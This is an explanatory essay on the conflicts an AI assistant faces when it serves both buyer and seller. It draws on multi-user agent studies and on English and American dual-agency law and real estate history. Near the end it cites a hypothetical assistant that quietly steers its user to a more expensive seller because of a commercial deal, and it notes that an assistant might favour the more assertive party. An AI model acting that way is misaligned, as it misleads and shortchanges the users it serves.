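# Duties of an assistant when both sides of an interaction are its users

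## When does one assistant serve both sides?

Two people who are dealing with each other sometimes use the same AI assistant, such as a buyer and a seller, two people who may date, or a candidate and an employer. Estate agents, lawyers and mediators have long faced versions of this situation. It has become common for AI assistants because they have so many users that two people negotiating with each other stand a fair chance of consulting the same one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million a week for ChatGPT.

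The seller and the buyer of a flat might both consult the same assistant. The seller asks how to price it and mentions that she would accept £400,000 if she had to. The buyer asks how to open the bidding and mentions that he could stretch to £430,000. Each has disclosed a reservation price, which is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. Any price between the two figures leaves both better off than no sale, so they are bargaining over how to divide the £30,000 difference. Whoever learns the other's figure can take nearly all of it, as a buyer who knows the seller would accept £400,000 could do by offering £401,000 and waiting for her to agree.

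In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and follows the principal's instructions. The person on the other side of the deal is the counterparty, so a buyer and seller are each other's counterparties. An agent normally owes its principal loyalty, which means acting for the principal without being swayed by its own interests or another client's. It also owes confidentiality, which means keeping private what the principal discloses in private. These duties rarely conflict when an agent has one principal, but they conflict immediately when it acts for both sides of the same transaction, which lawyers call dual agency. Loyalty to the buyer seems to require telling her every useful fact, including what the seller disclosed in confidence.

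Whether an AI assistant serves both sides depends on how its makers set it up. "The same assistant" can mean two conversations that share no information, or a single system that has access to both sides' reservation prices.

### Four arrangements

In the most common arrangement, the users may not notice that the same assistant is serving them both. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes people who use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies. ChatGPT may therefore write a message for one person and then, in another account, explain to the recipient what the sender probably meant. Each user has a separate agent with its own instructions and memory, even if both agents run on the same model. As long as the separation holds, neither agent has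 access to the other user's secrets, so it cannot reveal them.

Separate agents from one company matter more when they can act as well as advise. Meta now has a product for each side of a sale. *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru* (Hale, 2026) covers the worldwide release of its Business Agent, which works for small and medium-sized firms through WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Meta also has Muse, a personal agent for consumers. In *Agents* (2026), the technology commentator Sangeet Paul Choudary counts Muse among a new class of consumer representatives that can search, evaluate and eventually buy, and that may in future deal directly with agents on the other side of the market. If a Muse user buys from a shop that runs the Business Agent, Meta's software serves both the buyer and the seller.

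Meta would then have its own interest in the sale. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. A company on those terms earns money from a deal only if it closes, even when its user would do better to walk away. If the cut is a percentage, the company also earns slightly more when the buyer pays more. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial, separate agents traded for people on both sides of a market.

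A shared assistant is a single assistant that receives private information from both users and acts for both. The clearest worked example is the research protocol in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gives each of several simulated users a private session with one agent. At every turn, the users submit requests or information through their own sessions, and the agent receives all of these together with any shared material, such as a calendar. It then decides what to do and what, if anything, to write into the shared space. Each user gets a personal update that covers only their own requests and any change they have permission to see. The test cases come from office life: conflicting orders from a chief executive and an engineer, questions about a salary database, and a meeting to schedule. Under this protocol, the agent in the flat sale would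 have both the £400,000 and £430,000 figures in front of it while writing a separate reply to each person.

The assistant has much less to keep secret in a group chat, because everyone reads every message. The seller will not type her reservation price into a thread that includes the buyer. But loyalty is still a problem, because someone may ask the assistant in front of both of them whether £415,000 is a fair price.

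Products of this sort have come and gone quickly. In November 2025 OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT, which let a user add up to 20 people. It began to wind them down on 9 July 2026, and since then nobody has been able to create or join one. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that existing groups outside the United Kingdom can keep writing while messaging stays enabled. Meta AI could answer in WhatsApp groups when someone tagged it, but users complained in September 2026 that tagging had stopped working. WhatsApp had not confirmed any change when The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) appeared. For a more current example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe agents that reply in threads on Slack, a messaging service for teams, and can respond to relevant follow-up messages after someone has mentioned them once. Colleagues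 in a thread usually want the same thing, but a manager and an employee discussing a deadline may not.

The remaining arrangement is a service that introduces its users to each other. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes how an AI voice on the dating app Known interviewed Marie Lansley for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later, she received a match and a written summary of why the two might be compatible. Like a shared assistant, such a service collects private information from people on both sides, but it does so before they have any contact, and its choice of match determines whether they are introduced. The summary also has to include something about the match, who spoke to the AI in private.

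### What the two users want from each other

How much trouble it causes for one assistant to serve both sides depends on how much the users' interests conflict. The interests of two people looking for a partner mostly align, because both gain from a good match and from finding out early that a match is bad. An assistant that helps one of them be clear about what she wants usually helps the other as well.

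Even here the overlap is incomplete. Dani Cohen, a business owner in San Diego, told the Associated Press she would rather get an AI-written farewell than hear nothing from someone she had been seeing. Clara Sullivan, who studies in Los Angeles, said that learning an AI had written a match's messages would stop her from answering them. An assistant that polishes a shy man's messages to someone like Sullivan helps him in a way she would object to, and she may be its user too.

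When the seller and the buyer negotiate a price, their interests partly conflict. Both want a sale somewhere between £400,000 and £430,000, and both lose if bluffing ends the talks, but within that range every pound one gains is a pound the other loses. If the seller instead needed £430,000 and the buyer could pay only £400,000, no price would suit them both, and an assistant that knew both limits could save them weeks of pointless talks. Revealing the limits would help both users in the second case but could hurt one of them in the first, and the users can't tell which case they are in.

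Two people applying to rent the same flat are rivals, since only one can get it. The landlord is the counterparty of both, and the applicants may never learn of each other's existence. If both ask the same assistant to improve their application letters, both letters get better and their odds may stay about the same. If one mentions that she will offer three months' rent in advance, that information would be very useful to her rival. Unlike a buyer and seller, the applicants have no occasion to discuss the terms on which they share an adviser.

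Real dealings mix these relationships. The buyer and seller of the flat both want a quick survey but disagree about the price, and the buyer is also competing with other bidders who may be asking the same assistant what to offer.

### Why assistants have one user

Little in the design of current assistants prepares them to serve both sides. The standard chat format, as Yang and colleagues describe it, has a system role for standing instructions, a user role for the human and an assistant role for the model's replies. When two people take part, the software puts both in the user role and writes a name before each message. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested offered a separate role for each person. Some formats add a developer role, but it doesn't distinguish one end user from another.

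Training follows the same pattern. In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples that pair a request with a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training procedure typically combines their judgments into a single number, the reward, and trains the model to increase it. A single number can't separately record that an answer pleased the buyer and cost the seller £10,000.

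Even a product designed for groups can still treat its users individually. When OpenAI introduced group chats, it trained ChatGPT to follow the flow of conversation and decide when to reply and when to stay quiet. But OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* also says that each reply counted against the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, and that the model used depended on that person's subscription. A seller on an expensive plan and a buyer on the free one could have received answers from models of different strength in the same thread.

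The single-user design suits separate agents reasonably well, since each has one user to please. It suits a shared assistant badly, and new labels for the speakers would solve only part of the problem. A model can already tell well enough from names in the text who asked for what, but it has no rule for handling requests that conflict. Yang and colleagues expect that a model without such a rule may side with whoever writes most assertively or appears most often, and neither is a good basis for settling the price of a flat.

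### How other people get drawn in

An assistant designed for one person can end up involving several. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026, of assistants that were organised around one user but came to involve others. It sorts the ways this happens into five "pathways", each of which could occur in the flat sale.

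Several people may use one assistant or one account. Some of the studies covered people who shared a subscription to save money, where one person's private question about a quarrel could later be used against them in that quarrel. An assistant may also write to, or negotiate with, someone other than its user, as when the seller's agent answers the buyer's email. Two users with separate accounts may also depend on the same underlying system, which limits how separate their agents are. In one case, two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but both sessions used a cache, a store of recent data, that did not distinguish between them.

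The other two pathways involve people who never use the assistant. In one, the buyer pastes the seller's emails into his chat and asks what she is hiding, which puts her words in his assistant's context. In the other, he wears a recording device to the viewing, and it picks up what she says to her husband in the kitchen.

Chen and colleagues extracted 118 distinct risks from these studies, 94 of them supported by the studies' own evidence and the rest by argument. Only five concerned negotiation or commercial transactions, compared with 31 in companies and other organisations, so researchers have studied cases like the flat sale much less than those in organisations. The counts do not measure how often anything goes wrong. The reviewers included only studies that traced a risk, and they did not weigh the benefits of sharing an assistant. Someone had built or tested a response to 32 of the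 118 risks, while 70 had only a proposed one. The reviewers found no mechanism that had been shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a plan that is workable and fair to all of them.

### Which user should it help?

Yang and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Each user $i$ has a utility $U_i$, which measures how well an action serves that person, and a weight $w_i$, which expresses how much that person counts. The assistant should choose the action with the largest weighted sum $\sum_i w_i U_i$ among those that the rules on authority and access permit. Someone has to set the weights from outside the formula, and in their tests the researchers did so themselves. They ranked the chief executive above the engineer and gave equal weight to everyone who had to attend the meeting.

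A buyer and a seller have no such ranking, and equal weights do not help. Suppose each values every pound equally. At a price $p$ the seller gains $p - 400{,}000$ and the buyer gains $430{,}000 - p$. With both weights set to one, the gains add up to £30,000 at every price in the range, so the formula cannot determine the price. Slightly more weight for the seller makes £430,000 the best price, and slightly more for the buyer makes it £400,000. Multiplying the two gains instead of adding them would give the midpoint, £415,000, but somebody would have to choose that rule too, and defend it to a seller who believes she could have got £425,000 with her own adviser.

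An assistant with one user can follow the instruction "help the user" once it works out what that person wants. When its users are the buyer and the seller in the same sale, it knows what both want, but the instruction doesn't specify whether to help the seller by holding out for a higher price or the buyer by holding out for a lower one.

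## What does the law require of someone who acts for two opposed clients?

English and American courts let one person act for both sides of a deal if each client agrees after learning the relevant facts. The agent then owes loyalty to both clients, and the courts do not excuse the agent if being loyal to both is impossible. Most of the English cases concern estate agents and solicitors, the lawyers who handle house sales and other transactions.

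### Four rules for an agent with two principals

The usual starting point in England is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996). A solicitor acted for Mr and Mrs Towers, who were buying a house in Romford for £73,000. As was usual, he also acted for the building society lending them £59,000. The society made the loan on condition that the couple found the remaining £14,000 without borrowing. But they had arranged to leave £3,350 of an old bank debt unpaid and secure it on the new house. The solicitor knew this but either forgot it or failed to see that it mattered, and he told the society that there was no further borrowing. The couple defaulted, the house sold for a little under £53,000, and the society sued him for its whole loss.

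He admitted negligence, but a negligent adviser pays only for the loss that his mistake caused. The society hoped to escape that limit by showing that he had also been disloyal, so the court had to distinguish disloyalty from bad work. In *Mothew*, Lord Justice Millett defined a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another person in a particular matter, in circumstances that create trust and confidence. Loyalty is the duty that sets fiduciaries apart. Millett then set out four rules for a fiduciary with two principals.

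The "double employment rule" requires an adviser who acts for two principals to get the informed consent of both whenever their interests may conflict. An adviser who acted for both the seller and the buyer of a flat without telling them would be disloyal even before he gave any advice. In Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew, the building society could not complain on this ground, because it knew that the solicitor was also acting for the couple buying the house and had chosen him for that reason.

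A lawyer who acts for two opposed clients needs consent even from an experienced client. In the Queensland Court of Appeal's *Mantonella Pty Ltd v Thompson* (2009), a solicitor acted both for an estate selling a restaurant business for $15,000 and for the company buying it, which was run by an experienced and forceful businessman. The court held that the solicitor should still have told him about the conflict and advised him to see another lawyer. However, the company won no damages because its loss came from its own failure to give the restaurant's landlord a guarantee.

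Even with consent, the agent has a duty of good faith to act in the interests of each principal and must not set out to advance one at the other's expense. Whether he breaches this duty depends on what he intends. Estates Gazette's *Bristol & West Building Society v Mothew (t/a Stapely & Co)* reports that the Romford solicitor had not preferred one client to the other, so he was negligent at most, and the High Court would have to assess the loss his negligence had caused. Estates Gazette's *Birmingham Midshires Building Society v Infields (a firm)* reports a later case that a lender lost for the same reason. The person handling the matter had honestly, if foolishly, assumed that the lender had agreed to the borrower letting out the flat.

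Millett's next rule, the "no inhibition principle", requires an agent to serve each principal as faithfully as if that principal were the only one. Suppose an adviser thinks the buyer of a flat should open at £395,000, but suggests £410,000 because he would rather not upset the seller, who is also his client. He has broken this rule even if he wishes the buyer no harm, because he knowingly gave the buyer weaker advice than a lawyer with one client would have given. If he had forgotten to mention a lower figure, he would have been careless but not disloyal.

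Under the "actual conflict rule", agents must take care not to get into a position where they can do their duty to one principal only by failing the other. An agent who gets into that position may have to stop acting for at least one of them, and preferably both. Being unable to satisfy both is no defence. For example, an adviser to both sides of a sale who knows that the seller would accept £400,000 faces this conflict as soon as the buyer asks what to offer, unless the clients have agreed what should happen then. An adviser serving only the buyer would suggest £401,000, but that would use a limit the seller disclosed in confidence.

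These rules have become standard even though the court did not strictly need them to decide the case. Getzler (2006), in *Fiduciary Duty*, a note to an email list for lawyers, points out that the House of Lords later approved them in remarks that were also unnecessary to its decision, and he describes a growing pyramid of such remarks.

### The American version

In the United States the closest equivalent is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Judges often rely on it, though it is not a statute. Under section 8.03, an agent must not deal with the principal as an adverse party, or act for an adverse party, in a transaction connected with the agency. Section 8.06 allows this if the principal consents, but the agent must seek that consent in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect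 the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work, so a client's waiver of all objections to any future conflict is not enough.

Section 8.06 then deals with an agent who acts for both sides of one transaction. Such an agent must act in good faith and deal fairly with each principal, much as under *Mothew*, and must tell each of them about the other. He must also disclose to each any other fact that would reasonably affect that person's judgment. Read literally, this would include the seller's £400,000 limit, which would affect the buyer's judgment. The duty does not cover facts that a principal has said he does not wish to know, so a buyer and a seller could agree in advance that their adviser will keep both limits to himself. Millett's rules don't list what an agent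 must disclose, but they deal more directly with an agent whose two duties already conflict.

If an agent acts for two opposed clients without telling them and getting their consent, the deal itself may fail. In a case decided by the Massachusetts Appeals Court in 1982, an agent named Byers acted for several insurance companies that covered the same building. One of them, American Motorists, asked him to reduce its share of the risk. The judges held that everything he did after that was for American Motorists alone. He had not told the other insurers about his adverse interest or obtained their consent, so he could not bind them in American Motorists' favour.

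Some go-betweens have tried to escape these duties by denying that they were agents. In *Batson v. Strehlow*, a California Supreme Court case, the defendant argued that he was only a "middleman" or "finder" who had brought two parties together, and so could represent both without disclosing anything to either. The argument was awkward because the trial court had found that he was one of the buyers himself and had ordered him to return the commission.

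### The solicitors who knew too much

The idea that an agent can be liable for failing to do the impossible dates back at least to *Moody v Cox and Hatt*, a 1917 Court of Appeal case. Hatt, a solicitor, acted for Moody, who was buying a public house and four cottages for £8,400. Hatt and his managing clerk, Cox, were selling the property as trustees. Moody did not learn of a valuation below the contract price. The court rejected the two men's argument that their duty to get the best price for the trust's beneficiaries limited what Hatt owed to Moody.

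In *Hilton v Barker Booth and Eastwood* (2005), the House of Lords applied the same reasoning to a much larger loss. Ian Hilton, a small property developer, agreed to buy a site and build flats on it, and another man agreed to buy the finished development. Hilton did not know that the same firm of solicitors in Blackpool acted for both of them, or that the purchaser had recently been in prison for fraudulent trading and for offences committed while bankrupt. The firm knew about the convictions because it had defended him. According to the Estates Gazette case report, *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood*, Hilton borrowed heavily, the purchaser failed to complete, Hilton's business collapsed, and the bank eventually sold the sites at a large deficit.

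The trial judge accepted that Hilton would have withdrawn if he had known the purchaser's history, but awarded him nothing for the firm's silence. In the judge's view, the firm had done wrong only by acting for both men. If it had sent Hilton to another solicitor, as it should have, that solicitor would not have known about the convictions and Hilton would still have gone ahead. The Court of Appeal agreed. Law Gazette's *No need to give up client secrets, court tells solicitors* quotes one of the judges as saying that solicitors need not disclose one client's confidential information to another without consent. On that view, Hilton's contract with the firm contained an unspoken exception for anything the firm had to keep secret.

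The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, rejected the exception. The exception would in effect have required Hilton to agree that his solicitors owed him less than other solicitors would, because they had wrongly failed to send him elsewhere. Lord Walker thought it "contrary to common sense and justice" that one breach should excuse a worse one. The firm had a duty to give Hilton the information and a duty to the purchaser to keep it confidential. It could keep the information confidential, but then it had to compensate Hilton.

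The purchaser's convictions were not themselves confidential. The firm had to keep quiet about them because it had a duty to advance the purchaser's interests, and revealing that he was a fraudster would have harmed those interests. An adviser can therefore face this conflict without holding any secret in the ordinary sense.

Neil Jones, Hilton's solicitor in the appeal, told the Law Gazette that the Lords had corrected an anomaly. Under the lower court's rule, a solicitor was better off acting for both sides than for one, because acting for each client reduced the solicitor's duties to the other. Iain Fraser, who acted for the Blackpool firm, worried about firms that take on two clients innocently and discover the conflict later. Until then, the firm would have had a duty to tell each client what it knew about the other. It might remain liable even after sending one client to another solicitor,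 unless the new solicitor found out the same facts or should have done.

Jones's point explains why Hilton had to win. Fraser's worry is still fair, but this firm is a poor example of an innocent one. It knew both clients from the start, and it had its own stake in the deal because it had lent the purchaser his deposit. That loan also made the purchaser appear to have money.

### Two houses and one buyer

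In *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held that estate agents who kept quiet owed their client nothing. The agents were selling a seafront house there for Brenton Kelly and the house next door for a Mr Brant.

In April 1985 the agents showed both houses to the American businessman Ross Perot. He offered $2 million for Vertigo the next day, and Brant accepted two days later. The same day, Perot offered $2.5 million for Caliban. When one of the agents brought Kelly the offer, Kelly asked whether Perot might go higher. She said she felt he would not, though nothing prevented a counter-offer. She did not mention Vertigo. Kelly sold, then discovered that the Perot family had bought both houses, and refused to pay the $125,000 commission.

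The trial judge found for Kelly, awarding him $200,000 and cancelling the commission. Bermuda's Court of Appeal reversed this, partly because it saw no evidence that the family especially wanted adjoining houses. The Privy Council disagreed about the evidence but also ruled against Kelly. The information mattered to him because a buyer who wants two neighbouring properties may pay more than the ordinary price for the second.

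Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that an agent's duties depend on what the principal and agent agreed, including terms too obvious to state. Anyone who hires an estate agent knows that the agent has to act for competing sellers to do business, and that each seller tells the agent things in confidence. The contract must therefore allow the agent to act for rival sellers and to keep each one's secrets, and the duty of loyalty cannot demand more than the contract does. The agents' interest in earning a second commission was also not a breach, since the contract envisaged it.

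The judges considered whether the agents should have asked both sellers for permission to share the news, but Kelly had not argued this properly, and there was no evidence of what Brant would have said. They also thought Kelly had not proved any real loss. At most he had lost a chance to bargain for more, and he had given no evidence of how he would have used it. The only expert valuation put Caliban at between $2.1 million and $2.3 million, less than he got.

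### Can both decisions be right?

The two courts agree on the basic theory, since Lord Walker also said in *Hilton* that the terms of the contract may shape a solicitor's loyalty. The courts differ over what a court may read into a contract that does not mention conflicts between clients.

Part of the explanation is what each client knew. Kelly knew that his agents sold other people's houses. Hilton did not know that his solicitors were working for the purchaser, so he could hardly have agreed to let them hide things from him on the purchaser's behalf.

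The relationship between the two clients matters more. Kelly and Brant were rival sellers who might attract the same buyer, whereas Hilton and the purchaser were on opposite sides of one contract. Lord Browne-Wilkinson drew this distinction when he discussed an earlier case about insurance brokers. The brokers had arranged a policy for a client, and when he claimed on it they took instructions from the insurers, obtained a report for them and refused to show it to the client. Lord Browne-Wilkinson agreed that the brokers had broken their duty, since nothing in their arrangement with the client implied that they could work for the opposing side. *Kelly* therefore suits the case of an adviser to two people applying to rent the same flat, but it gives little help to someone who secretly advises both the buyer and the seller of one.

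Later judges have read *Kelly* narrowly. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2012), a blog post on Rossetti Marketing v Diamond Sofa, quotes Lord Neuberger's account of when an agent may act for principals with conflicting interests. The agent may do so if both principals have agreed and he can prove that he first told them everything relevant, or if the principal must have understood that the agent's business is to act for many people. Neuberger thought estate agents met the second condition but doubted that the reasoning should extend to other kinds of agent without clear evidence.

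Getzler thinks that *Kelly* was too quick to find that a client had waived his rights, and he reads *Hilton* as limiting that decision. He also believes that the Privy Council misused the Australian judgment it relied on in *Kelly*. In his reading, the Australian court used loyalty to raise the standard of commercial contracts, while the Privy Council relied on the contract to weaken the duty of loyalty. Whayman and Gibbs, in *How Contractual Terms Shape Fiduciary Duties*, accept that a fully informed principal may relax the duty and may profit from doing so, but note that judges and commentators have rarely examined how such permission works.

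The two decisions are consistent if *Kelly* covers only competing clients of an agent who obviously has many. It is still uncomfortable that Kelly had agreed to so little. He knew that his agents acted for other sellers, but nothing suggests he foresaw that they would hide from him that his buyer was also buying the house next door. If common knowledge of how a business works were enough to let an agent act for both sides of the same sale, *Hilton* would have very little effect.

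### When may a lawyer represent both sides?

American lawyers have their own code on acting for opposed clients, which is stricter than ordinary agency law. An older decision, *Smallwood v Overseas Storage Co*, stated the general rule that a lawyer may not represent adverse interests unless the conflict is negligible or there has been complete disclosure. A lawyer who breaks this rule is at fault even if the client suffers no damage in the ordinary sense.

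The modern rule is Model Rule 1.7 of the American Bar Association, which most states have adopted in some form. It applies when a lawyer would act directly against a current client, or when there is a significant risk that his duties to someone else or his own interests will limit what he can do for a client. He may go ahead if he reasonably believes he can represent each client competently and diligently, no law forbids it, and the clients are not making claims against each other in the same court case. Each client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing, but consent cannot make up for failing any of the other conditions.

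Under the official comments to the rule, a lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are "fundamentally antagonistic". He may represent people who broadly want the same thing but differ on some points, such as two founders setting up a business or relatives dividing an estate. Separate lawyers would cost them more and might cause a dispute. The buyer and seller of a flat could fall into either group. If they have settled on £415,000 and want someone to draw up the papers, they resemble the founders, but if they are still haggling, their lawyer would have to argue for both a higher and a lower price.

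According to another comment, a lawyer sometimes cannot even ask for consent, because one client will not allow the disclosure that the other would need in order to decide. To get Hilton's informed consent, his solicitors would have had to tell him about the convictions, which required the purchaser's permission. Even his consent would not have helped them, because, as CMS's *Potential pitfalls in acting for both sides* explains, the English rules of the time barred solicitors from acting for both sides of a property deal once a conflict arose.

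Lawyers have nevertheless long been attracted to the idea of serving everyone at once. The best-known example came up in 1916, when the US Senate held hearings on Louis Brandeis's nomination to the Supreme Court. One complaint concerned James Lennox, the owner of a failing leather business, who had come to Brandeis for help with his creditors. Brandeis's law partner became trustee of the business's assets for the creditors' benefit. When the arrangement later ended in bankruptcy proceedings, Lennox was dismayed to learn that Brandeis did not consider himself Lennox's lawyer. Asked whom he had represented, Brandeis reportedly answered that he had been counsel for the situation. "Lawyer for the situation" has since become the usual phrase for a lawyer who tries to find the best outcome for everyone involved. The Senate confirmed Brandeis, but Lennox's complaint is hard to dismiss, because he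 thought he had his own lawyer and found out otherwise when he most needed one.

In 1983 the American Bar Association adopted a separate rule, Model Rule 2.2, for lawyers acting as "intermediary" between clients. Many lawyers were then suspicious of representing several clients to settle their differences, and the rule established that it could be proper. The lawyer had to explain the risks and obtain each client's consent. He also had to believe that he could be impartial, that a solution in every client's best interests was possible, and that a failed attempt would do little harm to any of them. If any client asked him to withdraw, he had to stop representing all of them in the matter.

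The association deleted Rule 2.2 in 2002 on the advice of a commission that had reviewed the whole code. The commission found that lawyers had not understood how an "intermediary" differed from a mediator or from an ordinary lawyer with two clients. Rule 2.2 was also stricter in places than Rule 1.7, so a lawyer could avoid its limits by describing the same work as ordinary joint representation. By then the profession had largely accepted joint representation, so the practice no longer needed a separate rule to defend it. The association moved the useful parts into the comments on Rule 1.7, including a warning that a lawyer whose joint representation fails will ordinarily have to withdraw from representing all the clients. A new Rule 2.4 covers lawyers who act as neutrals, such as mediators, and so represent nobody.

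### Which of these reasons apply to software?

The legal duties do not transfer automatically to an AI assistant. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), point out that agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control, and that software does not agree to anything. The law also disciplines human agents by making them pay for misconduct and sometimes by prosecuting them, but neither penalty has any effect on a program. If anyone owes the users loyalty, it would have to be the company that runs the assistant, and a court would look at what that company had undertaken to do.

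Such a company might well cite *Kelly*. Everyone who uses ChatGPT knows that it has other users, just as Kelly knew that his agents had other sellers. That is a reasonable argument for letting ChatGPT help two rival applicants for a flat and keep what each has told it from the other. It is a much weaker argument for letting a single system advise both the buyer and the seller when it can see both their limits, because someone can know that an assistant has a billion users without knowing that the other party is one of them.

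The rules exist mainly because duties to two opposed clients can conflict however honest the adviser is. Hilton's solicitors would have faced the same two duties even if they had been scrupulous and had never lent anyone a deposit. A shared assistant instructed to get both the buyer and the seller the best price is in the same position. Better training would not resolve the conflict, so someone has to change the instructions or withhold one side's price limit from the assistant.

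The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025) starts from the rule that fiduciaries must hand over any profit they make from their position unless the principal has given fully informed consent to their keeping it. Estates Gazette's *Northampton Regional Livestock Centre Co Ltd v Cowling and another* attributes the conflict to the incentives of an agent who stands to be paid by both vendor and purchaser. In that case, an agent for the seller of a £2.25 million site had also arranged to receive a third of the buyer's profit on resale. The buyer resold the site for £5 million on the day the purchase completed, and the agent's share came to about £744,000.

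A language model receives no commission, so this reason applies to the company behind it rather than to the model itself. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed, whereas someone selling a house at least knows that the estate agent is on commission.

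Good faith is harder to apply to a model, because under *Mothew* it depends on what the agent intended. A model might regularly favour the more assertive user, as Yang and colleagues expect, without anyone intending it. An English court might well call that careless rather than disloyal, and the less assertive user would then have to prove her loss. That is difficult, as Kelly found when he could not show what he would have asked for or what Perot would have paid. With software, a tester can gather evidence that Kelly could never have had, by running the same negotiation a thousand times, swapping the two users' writing styles and checking whether the price changes.

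Software differs from a solicitor most in its memory. A human adviser cannot forget what another client has told him, so the Lords said that Hilton needed new solicitors and a completely fresh start. With an assistant, a separate session can provide this. An adviser who does not know the seller's limit faces no conflict over whether to reveal it. But this protects the adviser more than the client. The trial judge in *Hilton* found that with an independent solicitor, who would not have known about the convictions, Hilton would still have gone ahead with the deal that ruined him.

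Separate sessions also make it hard to apply the rule about ceasing to act. A law firm can check its list of clients before it accepts a new one, and if it finds a conflict it can tell the newcomer to go elsewhere. The Lords said that Hilton needed clear advice to find another solicitor as well as a refusal. ChatGPT has no client list to check when it helps the buyer in one account and the seller in another. To give it one, OpenAI would have to work out which users are dealing with each other and link their accounts, and would then hold both sides' limits in the same place.

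## What happened when estate agents represented both buyer and seller?

For most of the twentieth century, Americans who bought a house through an agent usually dealt with someone who legally worked for the seller. The seller hired a listing agent and promised a commission, which by the 1960s was typically 5 or 6% of the price. The listing agent entered the house in a multiple listing service, a database shared by local firms, and offered part of the commission to any agent who brought a buyer. An agent who accepted became the seller's sub-agent, with a duty to get the seller the highest price, even if she had spent weeks showing the buyer houses.

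*The Agency Mess* (Brobeck, 2019), a critique of American agency law, describes how the National Association of Realtors, the industry's main trade body, formally adopted sub-agency in the 1970s as the basis for all its members' dealings. Sub-agency let one firm, or even one agent, deal with both sides without owing loyalty to both, but it left nobody representing the buyer.

### What buyers told the seller's agent

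The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, investigated the industry from 1978 to 1981 and surveyed recent buyers and sellers. Its staff found that most buyers had misunderstood the arrangement. The FTC's *The Residential Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (1983) reports that 57% of all buyers thought the agent they dealt with represented them. For buyers whose agent was not the listing agent, it gives both 71% and 72%. Later writers often give 74%, which matches the share of sellers who thought the other firm's agent represented the buyer.

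The survey did not define "representing", so some buyers may have meant only that the agent had been helpful. Their behaviour is better evidence of what they believed. About 73% had told the agent the highest price they would pay, and 83% expected the agent to keep it confidential. In most cases, the agent had a legal duty to use that figure for the seller.

Agents passed on sellers' limits too. Some 62% of buyers said the agent had told them how low the seller would probably go, and 66% of sellers had heard how high the buyer would go. Even when only one agent handled the sale, 56% of buyers said they had learned the seller's likely limit. FTC staff noted that leaks in both directions could sometimes help the two sides agree sooner, because the agent was then acting as a kind of arbitrator. In the flat sale, an agent who told each side the other's limit might settle the price quickly, but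 one who told only the buyer would give him an advantage.

### Buyers get their own agents

Hawaii acted early, and in 1984 began to require firms with agents on both sides of a sale to disclose this to both clients in writing. Lawsuits, criticism from the FTC and press coverage pressured the rest of the industry, and by the mid-1990s the National Association of Realtors had stopped defending sub-agency as the general rule. Most states then passed laws that let buyers and sellers choose among several kinds of agent, including one who owed loyalty to the buyer alone. Forty-two states and the District of Columbia also allowed dual agency if the agent disclosed it.

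Agents' loyalties affected sale prices. *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?* (Kadiyali, Prince and Simon, 2012) cites earlier work by Curran and Schrag, who found that prices fell after states tried to ensure that buyers' agents owed loyalty to buyers.

The new laws did not end the confusion. In a 2018 survey of 1,004 American adults that Brobeck reports, half believed that agents must always represent the person they are working with, and another 16% thought this was almost always true. When the survey listed five kinds of agent, 55% said they did not understand the differences. In January 2019 a researcher posing as a buyer telephoned 30 listing agents. Nineteen offered to work with her without mentioning representation, and four suggested that they could represent her. Only seven indicated that they could not. Several asked how much she was willing to spend.

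Since August 2024, most buyers have had to sign a written agreement before an agent shows them a home. The rule comes from the National Association of Realtors' settlement of lawsuits by home sellers, who had accused the industry of keeping commissions high. The association agreed to pay $418 million and to stop listing agents from advertising a buyer's agent's share of the commission on its members' listing services. The buyer's agreement must state what the agent will earn, but it does not have to commit the agent to loyalty. Where state law permits, it can provide for dual agency or for help without loyalty to either side. A listing agent who shows her own listing only on the seller's behalf does not need a buyer's agreement.

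### What may an agent say about price?

An agent with a single client can give full advice on price. If she represents only the buyer of the flat, she may tell him to open at £395,000 and explain why, and she must not tell the seller that the buyer could reach £430,000. Under sub-agency, the buyer did not get this service. The FTC report quotes California's real estate commissioner, who said in 1979 that an agent should not suggest to a buyer that a house might sell for less than its listed price unless the seller had approved. The arrangements that replaced sub-agency differ mainly in how much advice on price each client can get.

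In disclosed dual agency, one agent represents both clients with their informed consent, which some states require in writing. Illinois has unusually exact rules. Without permission, the agent may not tell the buyer what the seller would accept below the listed price, or tell the seller what the buyer would pay. She also may not recommend a price for the buyer to offer or the seller to accept. She may show both clients what similar homes have sold for.

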